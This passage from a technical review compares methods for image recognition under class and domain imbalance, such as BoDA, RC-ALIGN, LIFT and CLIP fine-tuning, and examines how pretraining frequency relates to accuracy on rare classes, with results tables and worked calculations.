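| Benchmark | Method | Average | Many | Medium | Few | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraInc-MLT | ERM | 75.3 | 85.6 | 69.6 | 66.1 | 14.4 |
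| TerraInc-MLT | GroupDRO | 72.0 | 84.7 | 64.6 | 38.9 | 13.5 |
| TerraInc-MLT | Balanced softmax | 76.7 | 83.4 | 90.8 | 78.3 | 12.6 |
| TerraInc-MLT | cRT | 81.6 | 89.7 | 90.4 | 83.9 | 12.9 |
| DomainNet-MLT | ERM | 58.6 | 66.0 | 56.1 | 35.9 | 27.6 |
| DomainNet-MLT | GroupDRO | 53.6 | 61.8 | 49.1 | 30.7 | 22.0 |
| DomainNet-MLT | Balanced softmax | 58.9 | 64.3 | 60.9 | 42.4 | 28.2 |
| DomainNet-MLT | cRT | 60.4 | 66.8 | 61.6 | 45.7 | 29.7 |

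GroupDRO gives more weight in training to the domains with the largest errors. On TerraInc-MLT, its average accuracy is 3.3 points lower than ERM's, but its few-shot accuracy is 27.2 points lower. The few-shot scores are consistent with three domain-class pairs of 20 test images each. If so, these pairs make up about 8.5% of the test set, and the few-shot drop accounts for about 2.3 of the 3.3 points.

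Almost all of the loss occurs at L100, one of the four locations. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* reprints the results by location, and accuracy at L100 falls from 80.3% with ERM to 68.3% with GroupDRO. At the other three, it changes by between −2.4 and +0.7 points. The few-shot pairs are probably concentrated at L100. GroupDRO is not designed to protect them, because it weights whole domains. A location where common species are easy to recognise has a low average error and gets little weight, even if the model misses its rare species.

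Classifier retraining (cRT) first trains the network as usual, then keeps the features fixed and retrains only the final classifier, sampling every class equally often. On TerraInc-MLT, this raises few-shot accuracy from 66.1% to 83.9% and medium-shot accuracy from 69.6% to 90.4%. The features evidently already contained much of the information needed to recognise these pairs, but the original classifier used it poorly.

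Zero-shot accuracy stays near chance, at 12.9%, because cRT's second stage has no pictures of these class-domain pairs to draw. cRT also balances classes rather than class-domain pairs, so if a species has 4,000 pictures from one location and 10 from another, only about one in 400 of the pictures drawn for that species comes from the second location.

Balanced softmax corrects for class frequency during training, much like the logit-adjusted loss. On DomainNet-MLT, it beats ERM by only 0.3 points on average but by 6.5 points on few-shot pairs. Group weights of about 65%, 20%, 5% and 10% reproduce nearly all the published averages for this benchmark. With these weights, the change is roughly

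0.65 × (−1.7) + 0.20 × 4.8 + 0.05 × 6.5 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.2

A loss of 1.7 points on the many-shot pairs cancels most of the gains elsewhere. Few-shot pairs improve the most, but they make up so little of the test set that they add only 0.3 points to the average. Even a test set balanced over pairs therefore needs a breakdown by group.

Methods that try to make features independent of the domain have mixed results. One of them, CDANN, trains the network against a second network that predicts which domain an image of a given class came from. On TerraInc-MLT, it raises zero-shot accuracy to 20.4% but lowers few-shot accuracy to 43.9%. Removing location information from the features may stop the network from ruling out species that were missing from a location's training images, but may also discard information that helps it recognize rare ones.

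### The transferability graph

Yang and colleagues describe what a network has learned with a graph, in which each node is a domain-class pair. They build it in four steps:

1. Run the training images through the network and collect their features.
2. Average the features of each pair to get its mean.
3. For any two pairs, calculate the average distance from the first pair's features to the second pair's mean. They call this distance the transferability, although a smaller value means that the pairs are more alike.
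4. Summarise the distances with three averages.

The three averages are:

- α, the distance between the same class in different domains, such as cats at the two reserves
- β, the distance between different classes in the same domain, such as cats and deer at the first reserve
- γ, the distance between different classes in different domains, such as cats at the first reserve and deer at the second

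A useful network has a small α and large β and γ. If α were 5 and β were 3, a cat from the first reserve would look more like a deer from the same reserve than like a cat from the other reserve. The network would have grouped the pictures by place, and what it learned about cats at one reserve would help little at the other.

### How the BoDA loss works

Yang and colleagues turned this idea into a training loss called BoDA, for balanced domain-class distribution alignment. It starts from a simpler alignment loss. For a cat picture from the first reserve, with two reserves in total, this loss is

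loss = −ln [exp(−distance to the other cat mean) ÷ Σ exp(−distance to each other pair's mean)]

The sum covers every pair except the picture's own. With more than two domains, the loss is an average over the other domains. Suppose the picture is at a distance of 2 from the mean for cats at the second reserve, 2 from the mean for deer at the first and 4 from the mean for deer at the second. The fraction is then 0.47 and the loss is 0.76. If training reduces the first distance to 1 and leaves the others unchanged, the fraction rises to 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.35.

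This loss has two problems when the data are imbalanced. First, common pairs supply most of the images, so they dominate the total. To correct this, BoDA divides each distance by the number of training images in the image's own pair. Each image in a pair with 10 images then affects the features more strongly than each image in a pair with 4,000.

The second problem is that the mean of a few pictures is unreliable. Pulling 400 cats towards the mean of 12 could make the features of the 400 worse. BoDA therefore also multiplies each distance by

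(images in the target pair ÷ images in the picture's own pair)^ν

With the default ν of 1, this factor is about 33 when the rare cats move towards the common ones, and 0.03 in the opposite direction. So the rare pair adapts to the common pair, which hardly moves. Training minimises the sum of cross-entropy and a weighted BoDA loss.

The paper proves that a low BoDA loss, before the second correction, forces the three averages in the right direction. With N training images, D domains and C classes,

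total loss ≥ N ln [D − 1 + D(C − 1) exp(C(Dα − β − (D − 1)γ) ÷ N)]

The right-hand side rises with α and falls with β and γ. A network can therefore reach a low loss only if images of the same class from different domains lie close together relative to images of different classes.

Yang and colleagues measured both sides of the bound on Digits-MLT and found 2.929 and 2.925 per image. This close agreement is weak evidence of how strongly the loss shapes the features. With two domains and ten digits, each image has 19 other domain-digit pairs, and a network that placed all their means at the same distance would have a loss of ln 19, or 2.944. Both sides are close to this value because dividing by the number of images makes most distances tiny. The accuracy results are better evidence. Across the five benchmarks, adding the division by pair size improved on the plain alignment loss by an average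 of 2.3 points.

### How much BoDA adds for each group

The strongest version of BoDA also retrains the classifier in a second stage, as cRT does, and accounts for how widely each pair's features spread around their mean. The table shows how many points this version and cRT gain or lose compared with ERM.

| Benchmark | Method | Average | Many | Medium | Few | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
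| VLCS-MLT | cRT | 0.0 | −0.1 | +0.7 | – | −1.2 |
| VLCS-MLT | BoDA | +1.9 | +0.7 | +2.7 | – | +10.4 |
| PACS-MLT | cRT | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.3 | −4.0 | – |
| PACS-MLT | BoDA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 | – |
| OfficeHome-MLT | cRT | +0.5 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +0.9 | +1.7 |
| OfficeHome-MLT | BoDA | +1.7 | −0.1 | +2.9 | +1.1 | +3.4 |
| TerraInc-MLT | cRT | +6.3 | +4.1 | +20.8 | +17.8 | −1.5 |
| TerraInc-MLT | BoDA | +7.7 | +3.6 | +21.6 | +25.6 | +7.3 |
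| DomainNet-MLT | cRT | +1.8 | +0.8 | +5.5 | +9.8 | +2.1 |
| DomainNet-MLT | BoDA | +3.1 | +1.0 | +6.9 | +10.7 | +4.2 |

Much of BoDA's advantage over ERM on few-shot pairs seems to come from retraining the classifier. On DomainNet-MLT, BoDA gains 10.7 points over ERM on these pairs, while cRT, which retrains the classifier without any alignment, gains 9.8. On TerraInc-MLT, BoDA gains 25.6 points and cRT gains 17.8.

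Alignment makes a bigger difference for zero-shot pairs. BoDA's zero-shot accuracy is 11.6 points higher than cRT's on VLCS-MLT and 8.8 points higher on TerraInc-MLT, as expected if cRT only improves how the network uses existing features. Aligning a class's features across domains can help the network recognise the class in a domain where it had no training examples. But even with BoDA, accuracy on TerraInc-MLT is only 21.7% for zero-shot pairs, compared with 91.7% for few-shot pairs.

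The gap between 21.7% and 91.7% is surprisingly large for pairs that may differ by only a few training pictures. As in the NACTI experiment, frames from the same burst may have ended up in both the training and test sets. If so, the few-shot scores overstate how well the model recognises a rare species on another day. Keeping each burst entirely in the training set or the test set would show how much this affects the scores.

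### RC-ALIGN and the question of protocol

*Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (Yeom and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method, RC-ALIGN, which minimises the alignment loss from the risk bound discussed earlier. It repeatedly practises on an imitation of a new domain:

1. Set one of the training domains aside.
2. Take a trial training step on the other domains, using cross-entropy and the alignment loss on blends of features from two domains.
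3. Measure the loss of the adjusted network on the domain that was set aside.
4. Use that loss to update the original network, then repeat with another domain.

Yeom and colleagues describe their evaluation as leave-one-domain-out, in which a model is tested on a domain left out of training. But they copied the other methods' MDLT results from Yang and colleagues, who tested on domains included in training. If the two protocols differed, the results would not be comparable.

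The results indicate that Yeom and colleagues had training images from the test domains. Their tables report many- and medium-shot accuracy for every benchmark, but in a domain without training images, every class-domain pair would be zero-shot. Their appendix also states that they used the same data splits as the earlier methods. The size of their scores supports this too, as the table shows by comparing them with results on the original collections, where the test domain was new.

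| Collection | ERM, MLT version | ERM, new domain | RC-ALIGN, MLT version | RC-ALIGN, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 76.3 | 77.5 | 79.1 | 81.0 |
| PACS | 97.1 | 85.5 | 98.4 | 87.5 |
| OfficeHome | 80.7 | 66.5 | 83.3 | 70.9 |
| TerraInc | 75.3 | 46.1 | 83.9 | 52.6 |

On PACS, OfficeHome and TerraInc, RC-ALIGN scores 11 to 31 points higher on the MLT version than in a new domain, and ERM shows a similar gap. RC-ALIGN is very unlikely to reach 83.9% on unseen camera locations in one table and 52.6% in another. The MDLT scores therefore almost certainly come from seen domains, and "leave-one-domain-out" describes only how RC-ALIGN trains. VLCS is an exception for both methods, probably because its MLT version weights rare and common pairs equally.

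With the protocol settled, the scores can be compared with those of BoDA. The table uses the same version of BoDA as before.

| Benchmark | Method | Average | Many | Medium | Few | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS-MLT | BoDA | 78.2 | 85.3 | 79.3 | – | 43.3 |
| VLCS-MLT | RC-ALIGN | 79.1 | 86.9 | 79.5 | – | 39.4 |
| PACS-MLT | BoDA | 97.1 | 97.1 | 97.0 | 96.0 | – |
| PACS-MLT | RC-ALIGN | 98.4 | 98.3 | 99.7 | 98.7 | – |
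| OfficeHome-MLT | BoDA | 82.4 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 64.2 | 66.7 |
| OfficeHome-MLT | RC-ALIGN | 83.3 | 89.4 | 84.1 | 67.1 | 56.7 |
| TerraInc-MLT | BoDA | 83.0 | 89.2 | 91.2 | 91.7 | 21.7 |
| TerraInc-MLT | RC-ALIGN | 83.9 | 91.4 | 92.5 | 88.3 | 21.4 |
| DomainNet-MLT | BoDA | 61.7 | 67.0 | 63.0 | 46.6 | 31.8 |
| DomainNet-MLT | RC-ALIGN | 63.8 | 71.0 | 62.3 | 41.9 | 31.6 |

RC-ALIGN has a higher average than BoDA on all five benchmarks, which Yeom and colleagues present as evidence that it copes with severe class imbalance. It is more accurate on many-shot pairs in every benchmark, but less accurate on zero-shot pairs in all four benchmarks that have them, though two of these differences are only 0.2 and 0.3 points. On DomainNet-MLT, it is also 4.7 points worse on few-shot pairs, and its higher average comes entirely from the many-shot pairs.

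This is plausible given how the methods work. RC-ALIGN uses the alignment loss without BoDA's corrections for pair size, and it doesn't retrain the classifier with balanced classes. It also estimates each pair's mean from the current small training batch, which may contain one cat or none. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that these estimates can be unstable for tail classes.

They also built a sixth benchmark, DomainNet126-MLT, from a part of DomainNet with cleaner labels. It has 126 classes in four domains. Each class has 134 to 802 photographs and 1 to 249 paintings. RC-ALIGN again has the highest average, at 81.1%, while balanced softmax comes sixth, at 79.4%. But balanced softmax is the best method on few-shot pairs, with 68.1% against RC-ALIGN's 64.6%, and on zero-shot pairs, with 55.0% against 51.0%.

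### New camera locations

TerraInc also includes test locations that are absent from training. Its images come from TerraIncognita, a wildlife-camera dataset that Beery, Van Horn and Perona published in 2018. The columns for seen locations use the balanced MLT test sets, while the columns for unseen locations use each location's own mix of species.

| Location | ERM, seen | ERM, new | RC-ALIGN, new |
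|---|---|---|---|
| L100 | 80.3 | 49.8 | 63.2 |
| L38 | 71.2 | 42.1 | 50.7 |
| L43 | 82.2 | 56.9 | 54.9 |
| L46 | 67.4 | 35.7 | 41.5 |

ERM scores between 25 and 32 points lower at a new location. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the mix of species differs between locations, but it is large at all four. RC-ALIGN improves the average by 6.5 points, with a gain of 13.4 points at L100 and a loss of 2.0 at L43.

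BoDA without the correction for spread also raises accuracy in new domains, from 46.1% to 50.2% on TerraInc, from 66.5% to 69.3% on OfficeHome and from 40.9% to 42.7% on DomainNet. Yang and colleagues take these gains as a sign that imbalance across domains is an overlooked problem in ordinary tests of domain generalisation. Neither they nor Yeom and colleagues report these results by shot group. Common species make up most of the pictures at a new location, so a method could gain several points without recognising rare species any better. The camera-trap study by Liu and Burghardt described earlier shows how much recall can vary between rare species at new sites.

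### Rare classes that are missing from some training domains

Gu and colleagues designed their two datasets so that a class could be both rare overall and absent from some training domains. Besides ImageNet-LTS, they made AWA2-LTS, which has about 8,000 training images of 50 kinds of animal, with 20 to 1,565 images per class. They gave each training image one of five styles at random, but allowed fewer styles for less common classes. A rare animal such as the rat might therefore appear in only some styles, while a common animal appears in all five. The test images cover every class in every style.

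The table shows accuracy in the style left out of training, averaged over the five possible choices.

| Method | AWA2-LTS | ImageNet-LTS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 26.6 | 14.7 |
| Balanced softmax | 30.3 | 16.1 |
| MixStyle | 30.6 | 13.3 |
| MixStyle with balanced softmax | 32.4 | – |
| Gu and colleagues' full method | 35.7 | 17.5 |

MixStyle mixes the styles of training images inside the network to make the network less sensitive to style. On AWA2-LTS, MixStyle and balanced softmax each add about 4 points, and together they add 5.8, so they seem to address partly different problems. On ImageNet-LTS, MixStyle does worse than ordinary training, so a method designed for domain shift doesn't automatically help when there are many rare classes.

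The first part of Gu and colleagues' method deals with missing classes directly. Cross-entropy lowers the score of every wrong class for each training image. If a style has no pictures of rats, every image in that style teaches the network to lower its score for "rat", and it may learn that rats don't occur in that style. Gu and colleagues' loss for an image of class y is

loss = −ln [n_y exp(score of y) ÷ Σ n_c exp(score of c)]

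Here n is the number of training images a class has in the same domain as the current image. A class with no images in that domain has an n of 0, so it drops out of the sum, and training on the image no longer lowers that class's score. On AWA2-LTS, this change alone raises accuracy from 26.6% to 30.6%. Balanced softmax, which counts each class's images across all domains, reaches 30.3%, so most of the gain probably comes from correcting for overall class frequency.

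The full method also uses descriptions of the classes to estimate where the features of a missing class should lie, based on which classes are similar in meaning. It then adds some of the variation seen in common classes to similar rare ones, such as from a common deer to a rare antelope, on the assumption that similar animals vary in similar ways. Adding this variation to the new loss without first aligning the domains lowered accuracy from 30.6% to 26.2%, but adding it after alignment raised accuracy from 32.5% to 34.0%. Before alignment, much of the variation within a class comes from artistic style rather than from differences between the animals.

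Gu and colleagues also reduced the imbalance by removing images from the common classes, which cut the ratio between the largest and smallest class from 78 to 10. Accuracy on unseen styles fell from 26.6% to 13.9% with ordinary training and from 35.7% to 24.0% with their method. The training set had become more balanced but also much smaller. Without scores for each shot group, it's unclear whether accuracy fell only on the common classes or also on the rare ones. Rare classes may have been affected because the model had fewer images of common classes from which to learn how animals look in different styles.

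## Does training frequency still identify the weak classes of pretrained models?

Class counts in a long-tailed benchmark don't show where a pretrained model is weak before fine-tuning, because the model hasn't trained on that benchmark. They often do after fine-tuning, which can lower accuracy on classes with few images. How often a class appeared in the pretraining data is a better guide to the model's original weaknesses, but researchers can only estimate this frequency, and it predicts accuracy better for large groups of classes than for single ones.

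The number of images a class has in the benchmark's training set can differ enormously from the number it has in the pretraining data. A class with ten training images in ImageNet-LT counts as few-shot, but the web data used to train CLIP may have contained a million images of it.

### CLIP before and after fine-tuning

CLIP can classify a benchmark's images without training on that benchmark. Its text encoder converts each class name, usually placed in a phrase such as "a photo of a kitchen", into features. CLIP then picks the class whose text features are most similar to the image's features. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it uses none of the benchmark's training images, but CLIP's pretraining data may still contain many images of kitchens.

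Tian, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *VL-LTR*, tested a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder in this way. They also fine-tuned the image encoder on each benchmark's training images and trained their own method, which also uses sentences about each class, mostly from Wikipedia.

| Dataset | Model | Many | Medium | Few | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places-LT | Zero-shot CLIP | 37.5 | 37.5 | 40.1 | 38.0 |
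| Places-LT | Fine-tuned on images | 50.8 | 38.6 | 22.7 | 39.7 |
| Places-LT | Fine-tuned with text | 51.9 | 47.2 | 38.4 | 48.0 |
| ImageNet-LT | Zero-shot CLIP | 60.8 | 59.3 | 58.6 | 59.8 |
| ImageNet-LT | Fine-tuned on images | 74.4 | 56.9 | 34.5 | 60.5 |
| ImageNet-LT | Fine-tuned with text | 77.8 | 67.0 | 50.8 | 70.1 |

Zero-shot CLIP scores 2.6 points higher on the few-shot classes of Places-LT than on the rest, though a few easily recognised places could account for the difference because the group has only 71 classes. On ImageNet-LT, the many-, medium- and few-shot groups are within 2.2 points of each other. Ma, Geng and colleagues (2021) found similar results in *A Simple Long-Tailed Recognition Baseline via Vision-Language Model*, with 59.4%, 57.5% and 57.6%.

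This is expected for ImageNet-LT, because its rare classes were chosen largely at random. Common and rare classes should therefore have had similar numbers of images in CLIP's pretraining data.

Fine-tuning on images creates the few-shot deficit. Few-shot accuracy falls by 17.4 points on Places-LT and by 24.1 on ImageNet-LT, while many-shot accuracy rises by more than 13 points on both. Overall accuracy rises by 1.7 and 0.7 points respectively, so fine-tuning looks like a small improvement on average. Adding text recovers much of the loss, but few-shot accuracy is still lower than before any fine-tuning.

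### Why heavy fine-tuning hurts rare classes

*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* compares ways of fine-tuning a larger CLIP model, ViT-B/16, using the logit-adjusted loss. The table gives its results on ImageNet-LT, and the last column gives few-shot accuracy on Places-LT.

| Method | Many | Medium | Few | Overall | Few, Places-LT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.2 | 67.6 | 67.7 | 68.3 | 45.9 |
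| Classifier only | 77.6 | 73.7 | 68.0 | 74.4 | 48.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 82.2 | 73.9 | 53.8 | 74.4 | 36.2 |
| LIFT | 81.3 | 77.4 | 73.4 | 78.3 | 50.9 |

Training only the classifier and training the whole image encoder both give 74.4% overall accuracy, but their accuracy on few-shot classes differs by 14.2 points.

The paper traces the damage to the same mismatch between training and test features that *LIFT+* reports. Full fine-tuning separates the classes well, but the distances between images within a tail class no longer follow the same distribution in the training and test sets. The encoder has about 86 million parameters, enough to fit five photographs of a class very closely without generalizing to new ones.

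This undermines logit adjustment. Write P for probabilities in training and P′ for probabilities in testing. Up to a constant that is the same for all classes,

P(y|x) = P′(y|x) × [P(x|y) ÷ P′(x|y)] × [P(y) ÷ P′(y)]

Logit adjustment corrects the last factor but relies on the middle factor being 1, which is no longer true under the mismatch. The model then underestimates the probability of a tail class's test images given that class.

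LIFT avoids most of this by freezing the pretrained encoder and training small added modules. On ImageNet-LT it trains about 0.62 million parameters, less than 1% of the encoder's total. Which parameters are trained seems to matter less than how many. Training an arbitrary small subset of the existing weights instead gave a few-shot accuracy of 72.2%, close to LIFT's 73.4%.

Light fine-tuning isn't enough on its own, as the paper shows by adding LIFT's parts one at a time:

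| Parts in use | Many | Few | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with cross-entropy | 82.6 | 13.8 | 60.9 |
| + small modules in the encoder | 84.7 | 33.7 | 68.9 |
| + logit-adjusted loss | 79.7 | 61.7 | 74.9 |
| + classifier started from class names | 80.2 | 71.5 | 77.0 |
| + averaging over altered copies of each test image | 81.3 | 73.4 | 78.3 |

In the top row, the model still has CLIP's original features, but few-shot accuracy is only 13.8%. The new classifier has learned the benchmark's class frequencies and lost the information that the class names provided. So pretraining doesn't prevent ordinary frequency bias against rare classes. The logit-adjusted loss adds 28 points, and initializing the classifier from the class names adds almost 10.

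In Li and colleagues' comparison, full fine-tuning and LIFT used the same loss and starting point, so most of the gap in few-shot accuracy (51.0% for full fine-tuning, 72.8% for LIFT) probably comes from how much of the encoder changed.

Their results on iNaturalist 2018 show that few-shot classes need not be weak even after fine-tuning. LIFT scores 74.1% on many-shot species, 79.4% on medium-shot species and 81.5% on few-shot species. Full fine-tuning scores 69.7%, 71.9% and 71.7%. Fine-tuning had much less zero-shot accuracy to reduce here, since CLIP's zero-shot ResNet-50 model reached only 3.4% in Tian and colleagues' test. Species with few photographs may also happen to be easier to tell apart, since the number of photographs per species isn't random.

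### Estimating pretraining frequency

If the benchmark's counts don't explain where CLIP is weak before fine-tuning, perhaps the pretraining counts do. These are hard to obtain, because web images come with captions rather than class labels. Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, searched the captions of LAION-400M and LAION-2B, two public collections of about 400 million and 2 billion captioned images:

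1. Ask a language model for other names of the class, such as "Panthera tigris" for the tiger.
2. Find every caption that contains one of the names.
3. Ask a second language model whether each caption refers to the intended meaning, to remove tiger sharks and Tiger Woods.
4. Count the captions that remain.

They adjusted the class definitions until at least 85% of the retained captions in a small hand-checked sample were correct. They couldn't measure how many relevant captions the search missed. The search would also miss a photograph of a tiger if its caption didn't name the animal, such as "our holiday".

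Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, searched the images as well as the captions. They ran an image-tagging model over five pretraining datasets and counted an example only if both the tag and the caption matched the concept. Checking both matters because the concepts in the image and the caption didn't overlap at all in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset. But the tagging model may be worse at recognising rare things, which would make them look rarer than they are.

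Parashar and colleagues then compared the rarest 20% of classes with the other 80%, using zero-shot models trained on the same captions they had counted.

| Pretraining data | Test classes | Common 80% | Rare 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | ImageNet | 64.8 | 55.2 |
| LAION-400M | Average of nine datasets | 65.7 | 52.5 |
| LAION-2B | ImageNet | 68.0 | 61.0 |
| LAION-2B | Average of nine datasets | 68.6 | 58.4 |

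Grouping the ImageNet classes by pretraining frequency shows an accuracy gap of 7 to 10 points. Grouping the same 1,000 classes by their ImageNet-LT counts shows a gap of about 2 points for zero-shot CLIP. The models differ, but grouping by pretraining frequency reveals weaknesses that don't show up when classes are grouped by the benchmark's counts.

Some of the weakness on rare classes comes from the class names used in the prompts. ImageNet has a class called "cash machine", but "ATM" is ten times as frequent in LAION captions. Replacing each class name with its most frequent synonym raised the LAION-400M model's accuracy on the rare classes by 4.4 points across the nine datasets, without further training. The model had therefore already learned some of these classes under another name.

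Evening out the number of images per class helped common classes more than rare ones. Parashar and colleagues retrieved up to 500 pretraining images per class and trained a new classifier on them. Across the nine datasets, accuracy rose by 6.8 points on common classes and 3.5 on rare ones, so the gap widened from 13.2 to 16.5 points. The retrieved images of rare classes may have been fewer or less relevant, or the frozen features may have been worse for those classes from the start.

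### How well frequency predicts accuracy

Udandarao and colleagues studied 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets. For all ten CLIP models they tested, zero-shot accuracy followed roughly

average accuracy = a + b log₁₀(pretraining frequency)

If b were 5 points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples would add 5 points, and going from 10,000 to 100,000 would add another 5. The paper reports the same trend in image retrieval, in image generators and in models trained entirely on synthetic images.

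They also built a test set called Let It Wag!, with 130,000 images of 290 concepts that were among the rarest in all their pretraining datasets, such as the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, even though it has fewer classes to choose from. Rarity may not be the only reason, because similar snakes or birds are hard to tell apart anyway. The gap was already narrowing among larger models, where each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on Let It Wag!.

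The main objection concerns averaging. Both 2024 papers grouped concepts of similar frequency and plotted the average accuracy of each group, which hides how much individual classes vary. Suppose a tenfold increase in frequency adds 5 points on average, log₁₀ frequency has a standard deviation of 1, and equally common classes differ by a standard deviation of 20 points. The correlation between log frequency and accuracy is then

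- for single classes: 5 ÷ √(5² + 20²) = 0.24
- for averages of 100 classes: 5 ÷ √(5² + 2²) = 0.93

A nearly straight line through the averages is thus compatible with frequency being a poor guide to any one class.

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, looked at individual classes and found a weak relationship between a class's frequency and CLIP's accuracy on it. The relationship was weaker than in ordinary supervised models, and it weakened further as the pretraining data grew. How often CLIP predicted a class was almost unrelated to how common that class was.

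Even so, CLIP's accuracy varied greatly between classes. The models trained on at least 400 million pairs mostly confused a weak class with a few close neighbours and separated it well from everything else. For example, ImageNet has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which a model can't reliably tell apart however much data it is trained on.

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) points out that a rare combination can be easy if its parts are common. People write "yellow banana" less often than "green banana" because they expect bananas to be yellow, but a model can combine what it has learned about yellow things and about bananas. Concepts such as "before" are harder because the moments before a game look nothing like the moments before an exam.

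The relationship also may not extend to language models. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) examined when models learn to follow criteria such as "active voice" during pretraining. Across 1,270 fitted measures, the timing was uncorrelated with how often the criterion's name occurred in the training text. The experiment measured when a behaviour appeared rather than accuracy on a rare class, so it doesn't directly contradict the image results, but it is a reason for caution in generalising from them.

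### Why CLIP tolerates a long tail

Wen and colleagues trained small CLIP models and ordinary classifiers on the same images to find what causes the difference. One cause is the number of classes that compete at each step. In an ordinary classifier, every training image lowers the scores of all the other classes. If a class has five images in ImageNet-LT, those five raise its score and more than 115,000 others lower it.

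CLIP is instead trained to identify which caption in the current batch belongs to an image, so training doesn't lower the scores of classes absent from the batch. In one dataset, a batch of 1,024 images contained only about 600 of the 1,000 classes. The proportion is smaller still in web data, which covers far more concepts.

They copied this in an ordinary classifier by letting only a random subset of classes compete at each step. Its predictions became much less biased towards common classes, and subsets of about 100 classes worked best. Gu and colleagues' loss for classes missing from a domain uses a similar idea.

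More descriptive captions, more varied images of each class and more data also helped. Scale or prior knowledge of language seems essential. When Wen and colleagues cut the tail classes down to one image or none, a CLIP model trained from scratch on about 450,000 images failed on them too. It did far better with the frozen text encoder of a fully pretrained CLIP, which had already learned how the names of the rare classes relate to other words.

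### When the shifted test set is already familiar

Since CLIP probably saw many sketches in pretraining, its high accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch could reflect familiarity with sketches rather than an ability to cope with a new domain.

Results from Parashar and colleagues fit this explanation. The table compares their zero-shot model, trained on LAION-400M, with Li and colleagues' models, which started from the original CLIP.

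| Model | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | Share kept on V2 | Share kept on Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, ViT-B/32 | 62.9 | 55.1 | 49.4 | 88% | 79% |
| LIFT, ViT-B/16 | 77.1 | 67.5 | 44.8 | 88% | 58% |
| Full fine-tuning, ViT-B/16 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 36.4 | 87% | 51% |

On new photographs, all three keep nearly the same share of their accuracy. On sketches, the zero-shot model keeps a much larger share and has the highest accuracy, although it is by far the weakest on photographs. Fine-tuning on photographs seems to have helped mainly on photographs. LIFT's advantage over full fine-tuning on sketches may therefore come partly from preserving more of what CLIP had already learned about them. However, LAION-400M may simply contain more sketches than the original CLIP's training data. A fairer test would score the original CLIP on sketches before and after fine-tuning.

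Researchers can test the effect of overlap directly if they can retrain the model. Udandarao and colleagues took a pretraining set of 200 million images, removed the 50 million most similar to their test sets, and trained CLIP on the rest. Accuracy fell substantially but was still higher for more frequent concepts. Some of the fall may come from training on a quarter less data. According to Wen and colleagues, CLIP remained robust to natural shifts after the removal in an earlier experiment of this kind, so overlap doesn't explain all of its robustness.

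Overlap should raise the scores of all three ImageNet-LT groups about equally, because the classes in each group differ mainly by chance. It is therefore a bigger problem for claims about a model's robustness than for comparisons between the groups. It could distort those comparisons too if the rare classes are also rare in the real world. The web has many drawings of deer but probably very few of a rare wild cat, so overlap would raise the score for deer more.

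What matters for a shifted test set is how often the class appeared in that domain. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) offers a way to estimate this. It counts pairs of words in LAION-400M captions and calculates their pointwise mutual information:

PMI = ln [P(both words) ÷ (P(one word) × P(other word))]

The paper uses pointwise mutual information (PMI) to separate the effect of a rare combination of words from that of a rare word. If "snake" occurs in 1 caption in 10,000 and "sketch" in 1 in 100, both would appear in 1 caption in a million if the words occurred independently. If they appear together in only 1 in 10 million, the PMI is ln 0.1, or −2.3. Applying this method to class names and words such as "sketch" or "infrared" would give a rough pretraining count for each domain-class pair.

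### Counts that nobody has published

All these estimates need access to the pretraining data, which OpenAI has not fully disclosed for the original CLIP. Pretraining data can also remain imbalanced after a developer tries to balance it. MetaCLIP, a later model, used 500,000 search phrases and kept at most 20,000 images for each, but Parashar and colleagues found that over half the phrases had fewer than 50 images.

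A public dataset can serve as a rough substitute for a private one, since concepts that are rare in one web collection tend to be rare in others. Udandarao and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.76 between concept frequencies in LAION-400M and in three smaller datasets. If log frequencies were jointly normal with a correlation of 0.76, only about 60% of the concepts in the rarest fifth of one dataset would be in the rarest fifth of the other.

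### Rare categories in newer multimodal models

In early 2024, Parashar and colleagues found that GPT-4V, a chatbot that accepts images, failed to recognise the night snake, one of the rarest ImageNet classes in LAION. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4V, so this example is not evidence about current models.

*FishNet++* (2025) compared newer open models on frequent and rare fish species, with descriptions of 35,133 species as the possible answers. All of the models performed poorly. Qwen2.5-VL, which answers questions about images in words, did best on the frequent species, but SigLIP, which matches images with text as CLIP does, did best on the rare ones. Someone interested in rare fish would therefore have chosen the wrong model by relying on an average dominated by frequent species.

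The question format also affects the measured gap between common and rare species. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) tests species identification with both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Suppose a model can identify 60% of common species and 20% of rare ones, and guesses at random among four options for the rest. Its multiple-choice scores would be 70% and 40%, which would shrink the gap from 40 points to 30.

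Other recent benchmarks cover unusual content without measuring accuracy on rare classes. *WorldBench* (2026) has 2,000 questions about a wide range of visual concepts. The questions were chosen because leading models answered them wrongly, so low scores are built in, and per-class recall can't be calculated from one image per concept. *TAILOR* (2026) tests whether image and video generators can depict unusual physical interactions, which are rare events rather than rare classes. The generators perform worse on unconventional scenarios than on regular ones, and worst on impossible ones.

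### Reporting both counts

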